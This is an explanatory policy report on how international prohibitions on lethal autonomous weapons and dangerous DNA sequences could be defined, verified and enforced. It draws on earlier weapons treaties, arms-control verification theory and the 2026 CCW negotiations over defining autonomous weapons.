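# Red lines for autonomous weapons and dangerous DNA sequences: how international prohibitions could be defined, verified and enforced

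## What would it mean to draw an international red line around a weapon or a DNA sequence?

An international red line is a prohibition that governments agree to keep in all circumstances, even when breaking it would be useful. Two candidates are autonomous weapons and certain DNA sequences. An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets by itself. United Nations documents use the term lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. The DNA sequences are those that could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and companies can now make them to order. Both prohibitions would largely cover information, either a computer program or a genetic sequence, and much of that information also has lawful uses.

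### From activation to attack

An air force that wants to destroy the radars guiding an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles can launch a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Before launch, the crew sets the search area, the flight time and a target profile, which is the pattern the software treats as a target. Here, the profile is the radio signature of certain radars. In flight, the software compares each signal the munition receives with the profile, and when the match is close enough, the munition dives at the source and explodes. Nobody approves that particular strike. The crew knows what kind of object the weapon will hit and roughly where, but not which radar it will hit, exactly when, or who will be nearby.

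Other designs carry a camera, a heat sensor or a radar instead of the radio receiver. Their target profile may be a pattern that a machine-learning program has extracted from thousands of pictures of tanks, or of people. A remotely piloted drone can have the same camera and warhead, but its operator watches the video and orders the shot. A software update may be enough to turn it into an autonomous weapon. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though they are not yet widely used.

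### From text file to test tube

DNA is a long molecule with four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. The order of the letters is the sequence, so a gene can be written as text and sent by email. Nucleic acid synthesis means making DNA, or the related molecule RNA, from that text. A researcher pastes the sequence into a company's web form, and the company checks that it can build the piece. If the company practises synthesis screening, it also compares the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and looks into who the customer is. Machines then build short strands one unit at a time, technicians join them into longer pieces and check the result, and a courier delivers the DNA. With a benchtop synthesiser, customers can make the DNA in their own laboratory, so there is no parcel to stop and perhaps no second person to look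 at the order.

Researchers order DNA for vaccines, diagnostic tests, industrial enzymes and basic biology research. Turning a piece of DNA into a live germ takes further materials and skill, so a prohibition has to specify the stage at which the law begins to apply. Many rules do this by naming sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that call for extra checks because they are linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

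### The parts of a prohibition

A red line prohibits something without weighing its harm against its benefit in each case. A state that has accepted the ban on chemical weapons cannot justify using gas by arguing that it would shorten a particular battle. Many other legal rules about dangerous things do require that weighing. For example, a commander may attack a bridge if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the military advantage.

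A red line can have exceptions, as long as its text sets them in advance. Any prohibition has six parts, and negotiators can agree on one while leaving another unspecified.

| Part | What the text must settle | Autonomous weapons | DNA sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | What thing the ban covers | Every weapon that selects its own targets, or only those that target people | A fixed list of sequences, or any sequence that someone holds for a hostile purpose |
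| Forbidden acts | Developing, making, holding, transferring or using it | Use alone, or also building and exporting | Making and supplying, with or without possession |
| Persons bound | States, companies or individuals | Chiefly armed forces and arms makers | Chiefly synthesis companies, their customers and owners of benchtop machines |
| Exceptions | Who may still do what | Perhaps defences against incoming missiles | Vaccine, diagnostic and other peaceful research |
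| Checks | How others learn of a breach | Weapon reviews, records of attacks, inspections | Order records, customer checks, audits |
| Consequences | What follows a breach | Sanctions, trials, loss of trade | Refusal of the order, fines, prosecution |

What a ban covers affects how it can be verified and what exceptions it needs. If states banned only the use of autonomous weapons, an army could develop and store thousands of them without breaching the ban until it used them on the first day of a war. A ban on production and possession applies earlier, but it requires checks inside factories and laboratories. A ban on any sequence from a dangerous virus would affect many vaccine researchers, so it would need broad exceptions, which dishonest buyers would also claim.

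*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests defining a red line exactly enough that a tester can find out whether a system will cross it. The post recommends marking one boundary around what is definitely acceptable and another around what is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

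The same post separates banned uses from banned behaviours. A ban on a use forbids the people operating a system to have it perform an act, even if it is capable of doing so. A ban on a behaviour requires the developer to build the system so that it will not perform the act even on instruction, and to show this before release. The post lists lethal autonomous weapons among the uses and help with biological weapons among the behaviours. Legislators have so far mostly regulated use. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed rules in jurisdictions that host no leading developer and found that prohibitions address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Under a ban on use, enforcement begins only after harm has occurred. That may be tolerable for fraud, where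 a court can order repayment, but it is poorly suited to a pathogen that spreads.

### The law that already exists

A treaty binds only the states that join it. A government usually signs first and becomes bound later, when it ratifies. Some rules, however, bind every state because they have become customary law, which happens when states generally follow a rule and regard it as obligatory.

How a treaty body makes decisions matters as much as who belongs to it. States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The CCW works by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects, and drafters tend to weaken the wording until the most reluctant government can accept it. A text can pass more easily in the UN General Assembly, which votes by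 majority, but the Assembly's resolutions do not oblige states to act. States that want a treaty can also negotiate one outside both bodies without the objectors, but it would not bind those objectors.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, old or new. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, must take precautions to spare civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. An army that releases an autonomous weapon into a crowded town can break these rules without any new treaty. But IHL has no rule that forbids autonomous weapons as such, and a large part of the dispute is about whether one is needed.

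The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons and does have inspectors. Both treaties address governments. A company or private person breaks no rule until a state has put its treaty duties into national law, except for a few international crimes, such as war crimes, for which courts can try individuals directly. National law is especially important for DNA because the suppliers are mostly private firms. Commitments can also weaken at this step. In general-purpose AI, Schwab and colleagues found only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped in binding law, with the rest in guidance, strategies and similar documents.

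### What the two cases share, and where they part

Banning and destroying autonomous drones or dangerous DNA does not fully remove the danger, because the targeting software and the sequence file can survive as copies on other computers. Both kinds of information also have civilian uses. Software that recognises vehicles from the air can help traffic planners, and a virus's sequence can help people make a vaccine against it. Violations are also hard to detect by sight, since an autonomous drone may look exactly like a piloted one and a tube of dangerous DNA looks like a tube of harmless DNA. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council that the line between civilian and military technology is blurring and that military AI is within reach of non-state armed groups as well as states (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*,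 2026).

The politics of the two red lines are very different. Armed forces openly want autonomous weapons, because software may find and hit targets faster and more accurately than people can. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that countries with the technology are reluctant to accept limits on it, and that North Korea boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo system days before a UN conference on the subject. No state openly claims a right to biological weapons. The first obstacle to a ban on autonomous weapons is therefore getting the states that matter to accept one. For dangerous DNA, the principle has been settled for half a century, and the open problems are whom the ban covers, how precisely it is defined, and how anyone would know of a breach.

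### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The phrase "red lines" became widely used in AI policy through the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign run by two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025 at the high-level UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary, according to the campaign's press release (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). More than 200 people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported the launch and predicted that turning the words into action would be difficult.

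The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers think any treaty should contain a clear list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. They also described a more modest result for 2026, either a General Assembly resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching talks on a treaty. They gave examples of red lines but did not endorse any particular one.

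Two of the examples come close to addressing autonomous weapons and dangerous DNA. The first would ban deploying or using a weapon to kill people unless it stays under "meaningful human control" and someone is clearly answerable for what it does. Measured against the six parts, this ban is narrower than it sounds, because it covers deployment and use but not development, manufacture or storage, and it doesn't apply to a weapon that targets only radars or missiles. The second would prohibit deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction or violate the BWC and CWC. Because it applies only to AI systems, it would cover a chatbot that coached a would-be poisoner but not a company that made and shipped the DNA, so a prohibition on supply needs a separate text.

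The organisers tested such ideas on 4 December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held that year in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records the closed session, which brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. It lists proposals that drew notable support, though not necessarily consensus. On autonomous weapons, the participants discussed requiring explicit human confirmation before any lethal engagement, a stricter rule than the Global Call's example. Taken literally, this rule would ban all autonomous attacks on people, whereas "meaningful human control" might permit some if a commander had limited the weapon tightly enough beforehand. The report also notes that any confirmation rule is hard to verify, because outsiders can hardly tell whether a person judges each strike or merely approves whatever the machine proposes.

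Several participants wanted to use litigation and court rulings to extend the existing bans on biological and chemical weapons, the BWC and CWC, to AI, because a newly negotiated treaty might be weaker. The proposal makes sense for a prohibition that states already accept in public, but it does not remove the motive to cheat, and the same report lists the strategic value of offensive capabilities among the obstacles to restraint. Participants broadly preferred gradual steps through procurement rules, model laws and existing coalitions to waiting for an ambitious treaty. Many added that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification.

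By early December 2026 governments had not concluded the agreement that the Global Call sought. A statement of 21 September, endorsed by 22 political leaders according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, but it is not binding and sets no thresholds. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The United States and China signed neither document. They agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, but it is for discussing incidents and does not prohibit anything.

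Washington's objection goes beyond the details. At the Security Council's first meeting on the risks of the most advanced AI, on 23 September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Even a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI split a General Assembly committee by 79 votes to 57, with the European Union among the objectors, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes Guterres asking states on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", which would mean by late 2027.

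Countries dealt with DNA orders separately, through national rules such as the United States' screening policy of November 2026. Autonomous weapons came nearest to what the campaign had hoped for. In October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on rules, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia, Hürriyet Daily News reports. On 21 November, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where either country can block a text, decided only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

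## What do earlier weapons bans show about defining and checking a prohibition?

The CCW has banned a new kind of weapon before, when its members adopted a protocol against blinding lasers on 13 October 1995. Governments also agreed to ban chemical weapons in 1993, anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Each treaty defines the banned weapon by a different feature. Blinding lasers are defined by what they are designed to do, anti-personnel mines by what sets them off, cluster munitions by the number and weight of their parts, and chemical weapons by what their owner intends.

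### Lasers built to blind

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits using lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". It protects people looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. The words "one of" prevent an army from defending a blinding laser on the ground that it also measures distances. Parties may not transfer such weapons to anyone, but they may still develop, build and store them.

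The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that the protocol does not generally restrict laser systems in combat and that it accepts accidental blinding. Parties must take feasible precautions, including training, to avoid such accidents. In January 1995 the American delegate, Michael Matheson, opposed any ban because it would interfere with legitimate battlefield lasers. Nine months later the conference adopted wording that still allowed lasers aimed at optical equipment, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The narrow wording probably made it easier for the United States to change its position.

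Diplomats often cite this protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before armies use it widely. That is broadly right, although a 1997 CIA document reported more than 4,000 eye casualties among Iranian soldiers from Iraqi laser systems in the 1980s. The agency thought this number was high enough to suggest some deliberate use.

A definition based on design can cover new technology. It mentions no wavelength or power level, so it applies to any new type of laser built to blind people. But applying it requires evidence of what the designers intended. A laser that burns out a drone's camera can also destroy a retina, and only design papers, manuals and training would show which purpose the makers had. A drone maker could similarly say that its product was designed to wait for an operator's approval, even if the software allows it to attack without one.

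### What sets off a mine

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids many more acts. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. It must also destroy the mines it has, apart from a small number for training in mine clearance.

An anti-personnel mine is a mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The definition depends on how the mine is triggered. Pressure plates, tripwires and heat sensors all qualify, and so would a camera with image-recognition software, so drafters don't have to amend the text whenever sensors improve. A charge that a soldier fires by remote control while watching the target falls outside the definition because the soldier decides when it explodes. A ban on autonomous weapons would need a very similar distinction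 between weapons triggered by their targets and weapons fired by a person.

The definition also has gaps that a government can exploit. It excludes mines meant for vehicles, even those with a device that explodes when someone tampers with them. It covers only munitions placed under, on or near the ground or another surface, so a munition that circles overhead until it recognises a person is not a mine. Its scope also depends on the word "designed". The CCW's mine protocol, as amended in 1996, defines anti-personnel mines as those "primarily designed" to explode in a person's presence. The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposed "primarily", fearing that governments would claim some other main purpose for a mine that plainly kills people, and the Ottawa text omits the word. Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* goes further and covers mines "designed,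 altered or intended" to be exploded by a person, which includes mines modified after they left the factory.

The clear definition was one reason an important state, the United States, stayed out of the treaty. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, it asked for an exception for the Korean Peninsula and for a revised definition that would spare some anti-tank systems containing anti-personnel mines. The other states overwhelmingly refused, according to the Arms Control Association. Participants told the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, that the definition was among the hardest parts of the negotiation. Russia and China also never joined, and several European parties have since withdrawn.

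### Counting and weighing cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Many submunitions fail to explode at first and can kill civilians years later. CCW members negotiated for nearly seven weeks in 2008 without agreeing on a text, while a group of states concluded a treaty outside the CCW.

The treaty text from the United Nations defines the weapon as one "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions each weighing less than 20 kilograms". It then leaves out munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff, those that produce electrical or electronic effects, and those made only for air defence. A further exclusion applies to an explosive munition that meets all five of these conditions:

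- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it fails to go off;
- each also has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

An inspector with a scale and a technical drawing could check most of these conditions, which is an advantage over a test of design purpose. The drafters wanted to exempt weapons that avoid the two harms that prompted the treaty, indiscriminate effects over an area and unexploded remnants. But engineers can design weapons to fit a numerical limit. A shell with nine submunitions of five kilograms each is lawful if it meets the other three conditions, and the treaty includes no test of how often the electronics fail in mud or snow.

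The third condition makes the treaty awkward to copy for autonomous weapons. To detect and engage a single target object, a submunition needs a sensor and software that choose where it strikes after release, without a person approving the target. In 2008 the negotiators treated that ability as a reason to permit a weapon. Technical exclusions reflect what seemed safest to the drafters at the time, and later negotiators may see the same feature as the problem.

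### Purpose as the test

The bans on chemical and biological weapons rest on the general-purpose criterion, which prohibits any material held without a peaceful justification. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and publishes its text, which counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even chemicals intended for permitted purposes must be of types and quantities that fit those purposes.

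A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on life processes. A precursor is a reactant used at any stage of making a toxic chemical. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on poisoning; and law enforcement, including riot control. Munitions and equipment specifically designed for chemical attack also count as chemical weapons, even if they contain no chemical.

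The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) applies the same idea to living agents and toxins. Its first article forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. The BWC has no list of organisms. It also has no inspectors, which later negotiators have found hard to change.

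This technique covers the most weapons and stays current longest, since a poison that nobody had imagined in 1993 is illegal from the day someone makes it as a weapon. However, violations are hard to prove because inspectors cannot measure intention. The reference to types and quantities helps, because a government that holds a hundred times what its vaccine research could use needs to explain the excess. It helps much less where hostile and peaceful uses require similar amounts.

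The CWC therefore adds three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must report and inspectors may check. The schedules do not narrow the prohibition in Article II, although people often mistake them for a list of what the treaty bans. Drafters also learned to list families of chemicals as well as single substances. OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) explains that where an entry names a family with several possible chemical groups, every combination is covered unless the entry exempts it. The guide also warns against relying solely on registry numbers, which identify individual compounds.

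Even lists that cover whole families of chemicals fall behind. OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) records that on 27 November 2019 the parties approved changes to Schedule 1, the list of chemicals of greatest concern. The changes added nerve agents of the kind that had poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison already counted as a chemical weapon when it was used, but for more than a year and a half afterwards the parties had no routine duty to declare it.

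### How the CWC treats phosgene

Armies used phosgene gas to kill soldiers in the First World War, and chemical companies now make it in large amounts for plastics and foams. If a factory produces 5,000 tonnes a year and turns all of it into plastic, the phosgene meets the definition of a toxic chemical, but it is not a chemical weapon because its purpose is industrial and the quantity fits that purpose.

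The factory must still report its phosgene production. The American regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile lists phosgene in Schedule 3. The UK government (2025) tells British sites to declare in advance if they expect to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. International inspectors may visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes. They would compare the factory's declaration with its equipment and records, looking for signs that some of the gas had been diverted.

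If the same factory fills one artillery shell with phosgene, the gas in that shell is immediately a chemical weapon, and the 200-tonne threshold does not matter. The same applies to chlorine, which is in no schedule because so many industries depend on it. Water-treatment plants can lawfully use chlorine, but the chlorine in a bomb dropped on a Syrian town was a chemical weapon, which a treaty that relied only on its lists would not have covered.

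### Declarations, routine visits and challenges

Within 30 days of becoming bound by the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare any chemical weapons and weapons factories it has, along with its plans to destroy them, to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to *Information About the Convention* by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. After that, governments collect yearly declarations from their chemical companies and pass them to the OPCW. The duties are stricter for chemicals that are more useful for weapons and less useful for industry.

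| Category | Typical chemical | Declaration starts above | Routine inspection starts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents with little or no other use | Separate, stricter rules | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Agents and precursors with limited industrial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
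| Other organic chemicals | Unlisted products of adaptable plants | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some types | 200 tonnes a year |

UK government guidance (2025) gives the declaration levels for Schedule 2, and NACWC's *Thresholds* gives the inspection levels for Schedules 2 and 3 and for other plants. For Schedule 2, inspectors look at what a plant handled in any of the previous three years and what it expects to handle in the coming year, according to the treaty annex on the FAS site, so a year of low activity doesn't end the scrutiny.

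Routine inspections have the modest aim of checking that a site's declaration is accurate and its activities comply with the treaty, according to the UK government's advice to companies (2016). Inspectors also visit plants that make only unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment could be used to make something more dangerous. The treaty's drafters included this category to address the weakness of lists, since it covers what a plant could make as well as what it currently makes.

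Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. To check a secret site, any party may ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any location on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can block an abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. Because nobody has used the right, it is probably a weaker deterrent than the treaty's wording suggests.

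The appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, traces the long negotiation that produced this system, both between governments and with industry. Western states insisted on mandatory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987, but inspections could expose trade secrets at thousands of civilian plants. The solution was "managed access", which lets inspectors reach any site but allows the hosts to lock data in safes and cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies were already used to government inspectors at home, and by the 1990s their technology was mature enough that a visitor would learn little of commercial value. Biotechnology companies had many more trade secrets to protect, and they fought inspections under the BWC.

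The Ottawa Convention has far weaker checks. According to Vaynman and Volpe, parties report on their own mines and monitor one another with their own intelligence services, with a managed form of inspection available if needed. The laser protocol provides for no inspectors.

### When inspection reveals too much

Managed access worked for chemicals because hosts could hide their secrets without hiding a violation. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that hosts cannot do this for most weapons, and that this is the main reason rivals so rarely limit their arms.

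Coe and Vaynman start from the premise that an arms race wastes money, since two rivals could agree to the political outcome it would have produced and save what they would have spent. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. A state could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect wherever it likes, but Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections reveal more than compliance. An inspector who confirms that a base has no forbidden missiles also learns where its guards stand and how thick its walls are.

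They turn this into a bargaining model with two states. In each round, one state can secretly invest in a new weapon, and the other may detect the attempt. A deal without cooperative inspections holds if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side represents the temptation to cheat. A secret effort costs k and succeeds in one round with probability λ. Success is worth W to the cheater, which would get V if the deal ended. On the left-hand side, S is the total saving from avoiding the arms race or war, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses that reward if the finished weapon appears, or if the monitor detects the unfinished effort, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, a little below 1, discounts the next round.

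Solving for τ gives the least monitoring that can support a deal. This minimum rises when the weapon would shift the balance of power sharply or when a state could build it quickly. Letting in inspectors raises τ, but it also improves the monitor's prospects in a war. There is therefore also a maximum level of openness, beyond which the monitor would do better by attacking, or by arming against the weaknesses it has found, than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection system will satisfy both governments.

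Iraq after 1991 is their most striking case. It had suspended its forbidden programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. The office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and guarding Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

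Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit large warships without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and spies can see it in the dock. They failed to limit air and land forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so checking a limit on them would have required inspectors, and British officials feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies Britain had. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections of its own. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead allowed narrower inspections, with a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile leaving the site without revealing the details of permitted ones.

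Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. This shows that the settings matter, but not that fear of disclosure caused that share of the arming. There are also competing explanations. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone needs to design its inspections. According to the New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives a larger role to leadership changes and social unrest.

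Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that a state would want the weapon if there were no agreement, since otherwise no agreement would be needed. That was not true of many parties to the Ottawa Convention, which had little use for mines and joined for humanitarian reasons, whatever their neighbours did. The United States accepted the BWC without verification partly because it had already given up biological weapons as having little military value, and it assumed that Moscow had few reasons to cheat. The Soviet Union then built a large secret programme. A ban can do without strong checks as long as its members do not want the weapon, but members may misjudge whether the others want it.

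### Two variables that predict trouble

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to identify which technologies put governments in this position. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it between the two uses. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Outsiders need to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and doing so exposes more secrets when integration is high.

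They applied the two variables to 24 technologies from the industrial era onwards. A case from each combination shows the pattern.

| | Few other uses | Many uses in the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: limits without inspections | Warships between the world wars: limits that spies could check |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear fuel production: limits with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s: three rounds of talks, all failures |

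They call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone" and also place drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology there. The BWC is the only agreement they find in it. They count it as moderate support for their theory because it has no verification, which is generous given that the treaty is an exception. The theory is better at predicting what kind of treaty states will sign than whether they will sign one.

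The missile case also shows that a technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, but by the 1970s they could limit missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more emphasis on changes in the rockets themselves. Space launchers stayed on large open pads while military missiles moved into hardened silos, so American analysts could tell them apart. The difference between these explanations matters for autonomous weapons because better cameras do not help if permitted and forbidden weapons look identical, but a government could choose to build its permitted weapons to look different.

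### Where the two red lines fall

Autonomous weapons seem to belong in the dead zone because recognition software has many civilian uses and armed forces want it in aircraft, ships, vehicles and missiles. An inspector who could read the code might also learn what the sensors miss and how to fool them. The risk of revealing such knowledge makes Coe and Vaynman's maximum low.

The placement needs a correction, though, because Vaynman and Volpe measure whether an observer can tell military equipment from civilian equipment. That is easy for many autonomous weapons, since a munition with a warhead doesn't look like a civilian product. A ban, however, has to distinguish a weapon that waits for an operator from one that doesn't, and the two may share every visible part. Their data also leave out components and "enablers" that only improve other weapons, and autonomy is arguably one of these. Correcting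 for this makes the outlook worse for most drones but slightly better for equipment with a single job in a fixed place, such as a gun that covers a border strip, where an inspector could at least examine the firing circuit.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, governments should regulate behaviour rather than capabilities, because effects are easier to observe than possession. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach, banning the use of chemical and biological weapons while many parties kept the right to make them and to retaliate. The advice fits autonomous weapons imperfectly, because the crater left by a strike does not show whether a person approved it, whereas a gas attack leaves chemical traces in the soil and in the victims.

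DNA synthesis is in the same position as biotechnology in general. Armed forces make little use of biological weapons, but laboratories and companies everywhere use synthetic DNA, and an outsider cannot tell one tube of it from another by looking. "Dead zone" is a fair description when the suspected cheat is a government with its own laboratories and synthesis machines.

The trade-off between verification and secrecy that ruined so many arms talks is much less severe when private buyers order DNA from a commercial supplier. The order arrives as text, so a supplier that screens it can identify the sequence before making it, which an inspector at a drone factory cannot do with a drone. The supplier still has to work out the purpose. The customer has already shown the supplier its commercial secret in order to get the product. A national regulator who audits the supplier's records adds some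 risk of a leak, but the audit doesn't reveal any country's defences to a foreign army. The trade-off returns when a buyer makes DNA on its own benchtop machine and no longer has to send the sequence to anyone.

### The closest precedents

The Ottawa Convention is the closest model for the wording of a ban on autonomous weapons, because the objection in both cases is to a weapon that strikes when a sensor detects something, with no person deciding at that moment. A drafter could borrow its trigger test and its broad list of forbidden acts, and Canada's phrase "designed, altered or intended" would help cover weapons that change through a software update. But a ban on autonomous weapons would be easier to reverse. A mine's trigger usually stays as the factory made it, and a state that has destroyed its mines must manufacture new ones before it can break its promise, whereas a state that has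 removed autonomous targeting from its drones can restore it within hours. Armies also had other ways to hold ground without anti-personnel mines, while many now expect autonomy to be decisive in battles where an enemy jams the link between drone and pilot.

The laser protocol looks like a closer political match, because CCW members adopted it by consensus before the weapons were widely used. But it still allowed the laser functions that armies valued most. A similar agreement on autonomy would protect the uses that the major powers care about and might forbid little that they planned to do.

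The CWC is the better model for DNA because it combines a broad prohibition based on purpose with a changeable list that companies use to decide when to check. It also lists families of chemicals, an approach that would suit DNA sequences because they can vary slightly and keep the same function. Its quantity thresholds would not suit DNA. The CWC can ignore small producers of phosgene because a militarily useful amount weighs tonnes, but living cells can copy a piece of DNA, so a tiny order may matter as much as a large one. DNA checks also have to happen earlier, since a supplier must decide about a particular customer before shipping, whereas CWC inspectors compare a chemical plant's declarations with what it has already been making.

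## How could an autonomous weapon be defined in a treaty?

The wording closest to an agreed definition is in paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements, a non-binding text on what a future agreement about autonomous weapons could contain. The CCW's expert group, which is open to every member of the convention, adopted the elements on 4 September 2026, and no government objected. The CCW's members extended the talks in November. If those talks produce a treaty, its definition will probably start from paragraph 25.

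Paragraph 25 describes the weapons covered by the other paragraphs, including those on prohibitions and human control, but prohibits nothing itself. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept calling it a "working characterization" and avoided the word "definition". But any special rules that a treaty later added would not apply to a weapon outside this characterization, which would be subject only to the general law of armed conflict. Delegates therefore spent most of 31 August arguing about single words. The fullest record of the argument is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript generated by speech-recognition software.

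### The four conditions

The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the adopted sentence in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog of the European Journal of International Law. It sets four conditions:

- the weapon is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together";
- it is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target";
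- it can engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life";
- it can do so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The first condition covers a weapon whose parts are in different places, such as a radar on a hill, a computer in a truck and a launcher in a wood. Russia insisted on including such weapons. Israel worried that the definition would cover too much, since most weapons use outside information, and wanted to count only "integral" components. A November 2024 draft, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (2025), used the word "integrated", and GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had "functionally integrated" a year later. The chair replaced that phrase with "operate together" and explained that delegations understood the older term differently.

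To meet the second condition, the machine must identify, select and engage a target. It identifies a target by matching sensor data to a kind of object, selects it by choosing that object for attack, and engages it by striking. The November 2024 draft had "identify and/or select", so a machine that took only one of those two steps before attacking would have qualified. Norway's delegate described accepting the stricter wording as a big concession. South Africa wanted to narrow the definition further, to weapons that "positively" identify their targets. Norway objected that this would leave out weapons that identify targets badly, which are more worrying than accurate ones.

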